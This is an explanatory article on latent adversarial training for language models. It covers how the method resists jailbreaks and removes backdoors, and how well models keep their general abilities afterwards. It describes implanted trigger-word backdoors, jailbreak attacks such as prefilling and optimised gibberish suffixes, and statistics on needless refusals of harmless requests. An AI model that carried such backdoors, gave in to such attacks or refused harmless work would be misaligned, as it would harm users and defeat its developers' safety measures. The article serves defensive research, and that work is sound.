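# Capability retention claims for latent adversarial training

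## How latent adversarial training works and what retained capability means

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving well while a second procedure, the adversary, disturbs the values inside it. "Latent" refers to these inner values, which the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers have applied LAT to language models to make them resist jailbreaks (prompts that draw harmful answers from a safety-trained model), to remove backdoors (harmful behaviour that a secret trigger phrase sets off), and to stop knowledge from coming back after developers have tried to delete it.

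Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried the method on image classifiers, text classifiers and a chatbot, using an adversary that did not target a specific bad output. A few months later Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific harmful output to target. They reported that LAT strengthened existing defences with "little or no tradeoff in general performance". That would be unusual, because adversarial training typically lowers image models' accuracy on normal images, as Casper and colleagues point out. Developers may leave a working defence unused for that reason. Both teams used language models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

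### Fine-tuning and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust them using a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Refusal training is a type of fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request and less likely to give a harmful answer.

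Safety training seems to change a model's behaviour more than its ability. In a conference talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) described how testers kept extracting bomb-making instructions from models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Testers used fairly simple prompts to get instructions for Molotov cocktails from one model with very strong defences within about a day of its release. According to Casper, safety training works in typical situations but leaves the unwanted ability in place, and unusual prompts can still elicit it. This is the motivation for training on the model's internals.

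The inside looks like this. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B-chat, the chatbot that both teams used. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the work of one layer as

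$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ comes from a small network that processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector without replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are hidden activations. Activations differ for every prompt, whereas weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. LAT trains the model against temporary changes that an adversary makes to its activations, and this training permanently changes the weights.

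### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary adversarial training, which is older than LAT, disturbs the input:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired output $y$. With the weights $\theta$ fixed, the inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. For now, $f$ and $g$ are just the earlier and later parts of one model.

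An adversary can easily perturb an image, because it can change a pixel's value slightly. Text has no halfway point between two words, so the adversary has to search through strings of tokens, which is slow. R2D2, a defence of this kind, needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model as the LAT defence that Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with.

LAT moves the perturbation to a different place. Let $f$ carry the text as far as the activations of some chosen layer, and let $g$ carry those activations the rest of the way to a probability distribution over outputs. The objective becomes

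$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The only difference is that $\delta$ is now outside $f$. $\delta$ is a grid of numbers with one row per token and one column per dimension of the residual stream. Because these numbers vary smoothly, we can use calculus to find a bad perturbation directly.

The symbol $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest norm that $\delta$ may have. The language-model work usually uses the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. LAT with a budget of zero is plain fine-tuning, while a very large budget would let the adversary replace the model's representation of the prompt with almost anything. The effect of a given budget depends on the size of the model's activations, so a budget of 2 in one model may not be equivalent to a budget of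 2 in another. Both teams chose their values by trying several.

Casper and colleagues perturb a model's activations during training as a stand-in for jailbreaks and triggers that no one has found yet. Nobody expects a real attacker to alter the activations of a hosted chatbot, and they say explicitly that resisting such attacks is not their goal. Some of the perturbed states correspond to no possible prompt. They regard this as the source of the method's promise, because it lets training cover failures for which no example exists.

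### Two adversaries and one harmful request

The untargeted adversary pushes the model away from the desired output $y$. The targeted adversary pushes it toward a specific undesired output $\tilde{y}$:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues the targeted adversary does a bit of both. It minimises

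$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\tilde{y}) - \log\big(1 - P(y)\big)$$

where both probabilities are those of the perturbed model. The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes likelier, the second as the refusal becomes less likely.

Suppose a user asks a model for an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model has only three possible replies: a refusal ($y$), the fraudulent email ($\tilde{y}$), or nonsense, and that the adversary has only two perturbations within its budget, A and B. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

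| | Refusal | Fraudulent email | Nonsense | Untargeted objective (adversary maximises) | Targeted objective (adversary minimises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 8.11 |
| Perturbation A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Perturbation B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The untargeted adversary selects A because A makes the refusal least likely, and its objective doesn't penalize output that is mostly nonsense. The targeted adversary selects B, which produces the email. The untargeted version therefore trains the model to refuse when its activations are scrambled, while the targeted version trains it to refuse when it was about to comply.

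When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training on harmful requests, the two versions gave similar protection against some attacks. The untargeted version did much worse against prefilling (the attacker writes the opening words of the harmful answer) and against suffixes of optimised gibberish. It also reduced general performance less than the targeted version did, an early hint that the extra protection comes with some loss of general performance.

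### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the jailbreak experiments, one chatbot wrote the harmful answers and another, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals.

Next comes the search for $\delta$, by projected gradient descent (PGD). The weights stay frozen. The procedure calculates how the attack loss would change with each entry of $\delta$, moves every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then checks the norm. If the norm has gone over the budget, the procedure scales $\delta$ back: with $\epsilon = 6$ and a norm of 7.5, it multiplies every entry by 0.8. In symbols,

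$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

with $\eta$ the size of the move and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the scaling back. This repeats a fixed number of times.

Then the roles swap. The perturbation stays in place, and training adjusts the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \underbrace{-\log P(y) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde{y})\big)}_{\text{defence, with } \delta \text{ present}} + \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

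The defence loss is the attack loss with the two answers swapped. In the invented example, it is 0.04 with no perturbation and 3.91 under perturbation B. A model that already refuses this request learns almost nothing from plain refusal training on it. The adversary raises the loss nearly a hundredfold, so training pushes much harder to change the weights. The benign loss counteracts this push. It is computed on harmless text, always without an adversary, and rewards the model either for reproducing good answers or for staying close to its original predictions.

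LAT recipes differ considerably. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) re-trains LAT models as a baseline for its own defence, using 16 PGD iterations, a perturbation norm below 6.0 and four weight updates per perturbation, for 500 steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which applies LAT to keep models from leaking private data, uses 8 iterations, a perturbation budget of 2.0 and two updates, for 60 steps. It also stops lowering the probability of any token already below about 0.7 percent, which presumably avoids some unnecessary changes to the weights. He and colleagues estimate that searching for perturbations with 8 PGD iterations takes up about two thirds of all the computation in LAT.

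Casper and colleagues perturbed a single layer of Llama-2, the fourth of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own budget, and came to favour four layers spread evenly through the model. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. Their main jailbreak defence, RT-EAT-LAT (refusal training with embedding-space and latent adversaries), also perturbs the input embeddings, the vectors with which the tokens enter the first layer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model train on different completions and share only the prompt.

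### Why ordinary ability could suffer

The defence loss does not limit the weight changes to harmful requests. The model uses the same weights to turn a disturbed activation into a refusal as it does to answer a question about tax law or finish a line of code. Assogba and colleagues suggest superposition as one reason defences have side effects, because if a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions of the same vector, a change to one will also affect others.

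There is some direct evidence that safety and helpfulness depend on overlapping neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models separately for safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked neurons by how far each kind of training shifted their activity. The safety and helpfulness rankings were very similar, while the reasoning and information extraction rankings were much less similar to either. The team then copied the activity of roughly 15,000 shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained Llama-2 into a safety-trained one. Its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points and its score for unsafe output rose by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. None of these models went through LAT, so the result is only suggestive here, but if it carries over, LAT would likely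 damage the willingness to help sooner than the ability to reason.

A second worry concerns unreachable states, the activations that no prompt can produce. The University of Oxford's *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a project description for master's students, argues that training against them wastes capacity and degrades general ability. Casper and colleagues count training against these states as an advantage, and the project description offers no experiment to settle the disagreement. Several earlier studies of image models, which Casper and colleagues cite, found that latent perturbations improved performance on clean data. The mechanism gives reason to expect some decline in general ability but doesn't determine its size. The benign loss is meant to limit that decline, and how well it does so has to be measured.

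### Three scores, and what a falling score can mean

Retained capability is what a model can still do after safety training, compared with what it could do before. Sheshadri and colleagues measured it with three scores in their jailbreak experiments.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25 percent.

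MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended chat prompts in eight categories, and a language model grades the answers. The team used a single-turn version, without follow-up questions.

The benign compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that a model answers instead of refusing. GPT-4 wrote these requests to resemble the harmful ones in style, and a program counted refusals by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases.

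A lower score on any such test can have different causes. Suppose a model could give the boiling point of ethanol before training but scores zero on that question afterwards. It may have lost the fact, so that no rewording brings out the right figure. Or the fact may be intact but hidden, because the model now refuses chemistry questions or writes a correct sentence where the grading program expects a single letter. These failures are equally useless to a user who asks once, but a developer would care about the difference, because a hidden skill may need only a different prompt or a little retraining, while a lost one has to be taught again. If the skill is unchanged, the model answers as it did before under the same conditions.

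A model can keep a skill that no longer shows in its accuracy. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 percent to around 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then ran a recovery test, reasoning that recovered accuracy would be near zero if the knowledge were gone. The test indicated that the model had kept the knowledge, and the paper reports the same pattern in safety training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that accuracy at a single moment cannot be used to distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

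Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether models could recover knowledge they had been trained to unlearn. They took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cyber-security material and retrained them on the same two examples up to 20 times. Scores on tests of that material rose by 15.7 percentage points on average, which means that much of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. For ordinary skills, they relied on scores taken once, after training.

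A model can also keep its score on one test while losing much of it on another. When Assogba and colleagues applied LAT to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, its MMLU score barely changed, from 56.8 to 56.7, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 65.7 to 44.6. Judged on MMLU alone, the model would seem undamaged. Neither score shows whether it lost the ability to follow instructions or merely stopped displaying it, though a short round of retraining might. The losses varied across models. Qwen-2.5-7B lost under four points on IFEval, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 67 on IFEval and nearly ten on MMLU.

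## What the untargeted paper measured

Casper and colleagues measured "clean performance", which is how well a network does without an attack, on held-out data of the same kind it has just trained on. They did not use MMLU, MT-Bench or a benign compliance rate. In the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, they state that LAT usually improves clean performance relative to adversarial training. Because the comparison is with adversarial training, the claim can be true even if a LAT model performs worse than the model it started from.

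All three experiments follow the same plan. The team first fine-tuned a network on poisoned data to implant backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, with LAT, or with random noise of the same size as LAT's perturbations, applied at the same hidden layer. The noise is a control, because the adversary's search would be unnecessary if random noise worked as well as LAT.

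The team plotted results as changes over the second round of fine-tuning. A change of zero in clean performance therefore means that the network does as well on clean data as the poisoned one, which may be worse than the public model it came from. The plots leave out any harm from the first round.

### Many models on one plot

Adversarial training can make a model slightly more robust with little loss of accuracy, or much more robust with a larger loss, depending on the perturbation budget and when training stops. Casper and colleagues argue that developers will want different trade-offs for different uses, so they compared Pareto frontiers. *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates* (2023) defines a Pareto frontier as the set of best possible trade-offs between two measures. On the frontier, improving one measure means worsening the other.

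Suppose a team trains a classifier with several budgets and saves four checkpoints, or copies of the weights, along the way. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Budget | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Small | −0.2 | +3 |
| Q | Medium | −1.0 | +8 |
| R | Medium, trained longer | −1.5 | +6 |
| S | Large | −4.0 | +11 |

Q is better than R on both measures (it Pareto-dominates R), so there is no reason to choose R. The other three form the Pareto frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up.

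If the team published only P, readers would see a method with almost no side effects, while S alone would show them strong protection with a four-point loss of accuracy. Either report would be accurate but incomplete. Plotting all four checkpoints shows readers how much clean accuracy is lost for a given amount of protection, and makes a favourable choice of budget much harder to hide. Casper and colleagues ran each method several times with different budgets and tested several checkpoints from every run, which is the main strength of the untargeted paper as evidence on capability retention.

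The paper also summarizes each frontier by the area under it, which grows as the frontier moves toward better clean performance and robustness. Its percentages compare how much each method enlarged this area. For example, if adversarial training added 10 units and LAT added 16.8, LAT's improvement would be 68 percent greater. Because the area combines both measures, it can grow a lot without any gain in clean performance.

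### Images and descriptions of injuries

The first network was ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its clean measure was accuracy on the ordinary test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The team implanted eight backdoors, each of which made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature that some photographs already contained. The second round was one pass through clean training images, with LAT perturbing a layer near the end of the network. The team then tested the network against the triggers and against 18 kinds of image attack not used in its training.

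Every point on all the frontiers came from LAT. Its improvement in area was 68 percent greater than that of adversarial training for the unfamiliar attacks, 68 percent greater for the patch backdoors and 1.5 percent greater for the natural-feature backdoors. The first figure looks less impressive because most checkpoints from most adversarial training runs were *more* vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than the network had been before that training.

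The second network was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that the team trained to classify passages by whether they describe an injury to a person. Each of its eight backdoors was a single mislabelled passage that appeared 250 times in the training data. One, about an AI incident that killed everyone, was labelled "non-injurious". LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24, while adversarial training perturbed the input embeddings. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how deep in the network they apply the perturbation, and one might expect similar results.

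The clean measure was ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is unrelated to the Pareto area). A classifier scores each passage by how likely it is to describe an injury, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen injury passage scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two injury passages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the injury passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the cut-off for flagging a passage. This matters for a safety filter because a classifier that flags everything would catch every injury but be useless.

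LAT led by 1.1 percent in area on adversarial passages that people had written to fool such classifiers, and by 1.0 percent on backdoors. LAT models made up only part of these frontiers. Their advantage was at the "elbow", where a model balances clean and robust performance most evenly, and a developer who cared almost entirely about clean performance might have done as well with another method. Gains of about one percent are small enough that a few more training runs could change them.

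Clean performance is a fairly complete measure of retained capability for networks like these, since ResNet-50 only labels images and this DeBERTa model only flags injuries. The third experiment is harder to interpret because it uses a chatbot, which performs many different tasks.

### Llama-2 and the loss on desirable text

The team ran the chatbot experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, once with Anthropic-HH, which contains replies that human raters preferred and replies they rejected, and once with BeaverTails, which contains harmless and harmful replies. Each time, they first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has picked up bad material from the web. They also added eight backdoors by altering 25 desirable examples for each. In each backdoor, a keyword from the radio alphabet triggered a nonsense sentence. For example, "charlie" triggered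 "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" The second round of fine-tuning used only 10,000 desirable examples.

In this second round, the adversary acts on the harmless text. The objective has no separate benign loss like the one Sheshadri and colleagues later added, so anything that preserves ordinary behaviour has to come from these same examples.

The team then measured the model's loss on held-out desirable text, held-out undesirable text and the backdoor sentences. A good result is a low loss on the desirable text, meaning the model still predicts it well, and a high loss on the other two, meaning the model has become bad at producing them.

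| Text collection | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | All methods fall roughly on one line | LAT dominates adversarial training |
| BeaverTails | LAT dominates adversarial training | Adversarial training dominates LAT |

The line in the Anthropic-HH results means that loss on the preferred and rejected replies moved together. Casper and colleagues infer that the two sets of replies are very similar. If so, no method could make the model forget one set without damaging its performance on the other, whatever the budget. Retention therefore depends partly on how separable the wanted and unwanted behaviour are.

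The BeaverTails backdoors were the only case in which adversarial training broadly beat LAT. Both runs used the same eight sentences as backdoors, so the surrounding text must have made the difference, though the experiment does not show how. Under some settings, all three methods entrenched backdoors. The experiment used only two text collections and the backdoor results were split, so it offers little basis for predicting how LAT would affect a chatbot trained on a different collection.

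### Why one loss figure covers so little

The loss on a piece of text with $N$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

The held-out loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a conversation are ordinary words that any competent model predicts about equally well. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a digit in the answer to a calculation, and that training cuts the model's probability of the right digit from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on that token rises by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, but the average rises by only 0.0022. A model could therefore lose most of its arithmetic ability with almost no change in its average loss, and if the held-out text contained no arithmetic, the loss would not reflect the damage at all.

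The held-out text also resembles the training text. Training on ten thousand desirable replies lowers a model's loss on further replies from the same source, because the model learns their tone, length and subject matter. This can hide damage to translation or programming, and the average may even improve while the model gets worse at most of what people use it for.

Another problem is that the model doesn't write anything in this test. The researchers give it a reply written by someone else and record the probability it assigns to each token. A model could assign high probability to a helpful reply and still begin its own with a refusal, because a change in the first few words can redirect everything after them. If some of the desirable replies are refusals, a model that has become more likely to refuse could score better. The loss is therefore weak evidence for or against over-refusal.

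This does not undermine the paper's conclusion, which is about the trade-off between clean and robust performance on a given task. Casper and colleagues list the lack of jailbreak tests as a limitation. They also did not measure a chatbot's general abilities after LAT, so the paper does not show that a chatbot keeps them.

### The layer behind the frontier

The Pareto plots show the budget and the stopping point more clearly than the choice of layer. The team had chosen the layer beforehand by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. In preliminary experiments, LAT at the wrong layer did worse than adversarial training, and Casper and colleagues call this sensitivity to layer the method's main drawback.

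The untargeted paper reports one comparison of layers, for the injury classifier. It averages three training runs per layer, and the adversary's budget is a fixed share of the size of the activations, so that no layer faces a relatively stronger adversary. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. A developer applying LAT to an unfamiliar model would have to repeat this search, and could lose more clean performance than the published frontiers suggest until they found a good layer.

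Two other choices are relevant to clean performance. The team clipped the perturbed activations to each batch's natural range to stop the adversary from pushing the network into irrelevant states. Because a single norm is harder to justify for activations than for pixels, they also tried a perturbation budget that allows larger changes to neurons whose activations vary more, but it made no clear difference.

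### Untargeted LAT with the three scores

Sheshadri and colleagues reported the missing chatbot scores for a closely related method. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta chatbot, with an untargeted version of their own jailbreak defence and gave it the same tests as the targeted version. The table compares it with the original model and plain refusal training. The attack figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

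| | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Benign compliance rate (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Prefilling (%) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| Optimised gibberish suffix (%) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model (%) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix (%) | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

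Untargeted LAT barely changed all three capability scores. It scored 0.2 points lower than the original model on MMLU, while targeted LAT scored 2.5 points lower. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that untargeted LAT harms capabilities more than refusal training does, but the two methods differ by only 0.3 points on MMLU and 0.1 on compliance, and they tie on MT-Bench. These figures are averages over three training runs, and for practical purposes the two methods perform equally on these tests.

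The protection is less consistent. Untargeted LAT protected better than refusal training when another model rewrote the prompts and when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of compliance. It did worse against the gibberish suffixes and far worse against prefilling, where attackers succeeded nearly three times as often as after refusal training alone. It also used about nine times as much computation as refusal training.

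This training method also differs from the one Casper and colleagues used. The adversary perturbed several layers instead of one, and the training included a benign loss. That loss may have contributed as much to the steady scores as the gentler adversary did.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe their aim as a better Pareto frontier, but their comparison has only one entry for each method. Neither the untargeted nor the targeted version dominates the other. With a larger budget, the untargeted version might have matched the targeted version's protection with either a smaller or a larger loss in MMLU. A plot over several budgets, like those in the earlier paper, could have shown which.

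## The three capability scores in the targeted paper's jailbreak experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues measured targeted LAT's 2.5-point loss on MMLU in the main jailbreak experiment of their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained two Meta chatbots, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to resist jailbreaks, and compared each model's MMLU, MT-Bench and benign compliance scores before and after training. The claim that targeted LAT preserves a chatbot's general abilities rests mostly on these six comparisons.

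### Four defences and two chatbots

To get a variety of harmful requests, the team showed Mistral-7B, another small language model, a few examples from an existing collection and had it write more. They kept requests of medium length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group. Zephyr-7B, a model trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. The team appears to have used the same refusals for Llama-3. If so, Llama-3 learned to refuse in the style of the older Llama-2.

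They then trained copies of Llama-2 with four defences. The simplest was refusal training (RT). R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) searches for gibberish strings that make the model comply when an attacker adds them to a request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. RT-EAT combines RT with an adversary that perturbs only the input embeddings, and RT-EAT-LAT adds adversaries at four hidden layers.

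RT-EAT and RT-EAT-LAT differ only in the hidden-layer adversaries, so the gap between their scores is the best available estimate of LAT's own effect on Llama-2. On Llama-3, the team compared only refusal training and RT-EAT-LAT, so any loss there could come from the perturbed embeddings, the perturbed hidden layers or the combination. The team also used a different benign loss for each chatbot, so a difference between the Llama-2 and Llama-3 results may have little to do with the chatbots themselves.

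The team ran each defence three times with different random seeds, which control random parts of training such as the order of the examples. The figures after "±" below are standard errors of the mean over those three runs. The original models' scores have no standard errors because the team did not retrain those models.

| | MMLU | MT-Bench | Benign compliance rate | Computation (RT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
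| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 0.464 | 0.633 | 0.976 | 0 |
| RT | 0.456 ± 0.012 | 0.632 ± 0.045 | 0.936 ± 0.035 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 0.441 ± 0.001 | 0.569 ± 0.029 | 0.938 ± 0.021 | 6,558 |
| RT-EAT | 0.448 ± 0.003 | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.944 ± 0.028 | 9 |
| RT-EAT-LAT | 0.454 ± 0.001 | 0.586 ± 0.007 | 0.962 ± 0.016 | 9 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 0.638 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0 |
| RT | 0.639 ± 0.000 | 0.836 ± 0.009 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1 |
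| RT-EAT-LAT | 0.613 ± 0.009 | 0.829 ± 0.013 | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 9 |

### Which baseline to subtract

All six RT-EAT-LAT scores are lower than those of the original chatbots. How much the method appears to reduce capability depends a good deal on which other model it is compared with, as the score differences show. These are in hundredths, so a fall from 0.638 to 0.613 appears as −2.5.

| RT-EAT-LAT compared with | MMLU | MT-Bench | Benign compliance rate |
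|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | −1.0 | −4.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama-2 with RT | −0.2 | −4.6 | +2.6 |
| Llama-2 with R2D2 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2 with RT-EAT | +0.6 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Original Llama-3 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3 with RT | −2.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

RT-EAT-LAT did better than R2D2 on all three scores and needed about 1/36 of the GPU-hours. A developer choosing between these two methods has little reason to pick R2D2.

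Most developers, however, would start from a chatbot that already works and want to know what they would lose by adding LAT. The relevant rows for them are those for the original models and perhaps those for refusal training, the alternative that takes less compute. Sheshadri and colleagues state that refusal training beat their method on all three scores for Llama-3. For Llama-2, they discuss only the comparisons with R2D2 and RT-EAT. Refusal training also did better on MMLU and MT-Bench for Llama-2, but the MMLU gap is negligible, and the MT-Bench gap is uncertain because scores varied so much among the three refusal-trained models.

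### MMLU as a share of above-chance accuracy

A fall from 63.8 to 61.3 percent on MMLU sounds slight, but part of each score is luck. Only the part above the 25 percent that guessing earns reflects ability, and RT-EAT-LAT kept this share of it:

$$\frac{0.613 - 0.25}{0.638 - 0.25} = \frac{0.363}{0.388} \approx 0.94$$

Llama-3 therefore lost about 6 percent of its above-chance accuracy.

The raw score understates the change because it includes answers that are right by chance. Suppose that a model either can answer a question or picks an option at random. On 1,000 questions, the original Llama-3 could answer about 517 and would get another 121 right by chance. After LAT, it could answer about 484 and would get 129 right by chance. It would lose 33 answers but get eight of those questions right by chance, so the score would fall by only 25. These counts are rough because real models can often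 rule out an option or two even when they can't identify the answer.

The same correction makes the two chatbots' losses more similar. Llama-3 lost 2.5 points of raw MMLU accuracy, more than twice Llama-2's 1.0, but Llama-2 started only 21.4 points above chance. As a share of the above-chance score, Llama-3 lost 6.4 percent and Llama-2 lost 4.7 percent. By this measure, Llama-2 lost 10.7 percent with R2D2, 7.5 percent with RT-EAT and 3.7 percent with refusal training.

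The original Llama-3 model scored 17.4 points higher than the original Llama-2 model, so the loss from RT-EAT-LAT was about a seventh of Meta's gain between one generation of small chatbots and the next. That loss is modest for a system whose main risk is misuse, but it would be harder to justify for one that mostly answers factual questions from trusted staff.

An average over three runs also hides some of the risk to a developer, who deploys only one model. A standard error of 0.9 points over three runs implies that individual runs typically differed from their mean by about 1.6 points ($0.9 \times \sqrt{3}$). One run might end up a point below the original Llama-3 and another four points below. The three refusal-trained versions of Llama-3 had nearly identical MMLU scores. LAT did not consistently make scores less predictable, though, since on Llama-2 the refusal-trained models varied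 far more than the LAT models. Sheshadri and colleagues released three LAT and three refusal-trained checkpoints of Llama-3, presumably the runs behind these averages, so other researchers can measure the spread.

### MT-Bench and refusals

Llama-2's largest loss was on MT-Bench, where RT-EAT-LAT lowered its score by about 7 percent, from 0.633 to 0.586. On MT-Bench's usual ten-point scale, the average fell from about 6.3 to 5.9, which could mean slightly worse answers throughout or much worse answers to a few prompts.

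The hidden-layer adversaries are the most likely cause of the drop. The team included the same ordinary conversations in the training of every Llama-2 version, so those conversations alone can't explain it. Perturbing the embeddings can't explain much of it either, because RT-EAT scored 0.622 and its three runs agreed closely. Most of the decline appeared when the team also perturbed the four hidden layers. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that LAT itself, rather than refusal training or adversarial training in general, makes a chatbot's answers worse.

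On Llama-3 the MT-Bench score fell by 0.010, less than its standard error of 0.013, so the fall may be due to chance. Llama-2 lost more on open-ended answers, while Llama-3 lost more on exam questions. A developer who tried LAT on one chatbot and checked only the score that fell there would have had little basis for predicting LAT's effect on the other.

Benign compliance is easier to judge as a rate of refusal. The original Llama-2 refused 2.4 percent of the harmless requests. After RT-EAT-LAT it refused 3.8 percent, an increase of more than half, though from a low starting point. The rate was 6.4 percent after refusal training alone, 6.2 after R2D2 and 5.6 after RT-EAT. RT-EAT-LAT therefore produced the fewest needless refusals of the four methods, even though it uses the most adversaries. But the standard errors run from 1.6 to 3.5 points, so another three runs could change the ranking.

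Llama-3 answered every harmless request before training and 99.8 percent afterwards, even though its exam marks fell. The overlap that Chen and colleagues found between safety and helpfulness neurons might have suggested the reverse, with Llama-3 refusing harmless requests well before its exam marks suffered. The benign loss may have protected the model's willingness to help better than it protected factual knowledge, or the requests may have been too obviously harmless to provoke a refusal. Later researchers have used harder requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which develops a variant of LAT whose adversary needs no specific harmful answer to aim for, tests over-refusal on requests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

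### What the loss bought

The team attacked each model in six ways. They asked for harmful content directly, had another model rewrite the requests, wrote the opening words of the harmful answer themselves (prefilling), added two kinds of optimised gibberish, and filled the prompt with examples of compliance followed by more gibberish. They used a grading program based on GPT-4o to determine which attacks succeeded. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks and the rate for the most successful attack. The second figure may be more relevant to safety, because a determined attacker will keep using what works.

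| | Llama-2, average (%) | Llama-2, best attack (%) | Llama-3, average (%) | Llama-3, best attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.2 | 27.7 | 19.6 | 48.8 |
| RT | 11.2 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| R2D2 | 2.9 | 7.3 | – | – |
| RT-EAT | 1.7 | 4.3 | – | – |
| RT-EAT-LAT | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Llama-3 became much safer with a fairly small loss on MMLU. Its score fell by 2.5 points, while the average attack success rate fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent. Prefilling attacks had worked almost half the time, and their success rate fell to about 7 percent.

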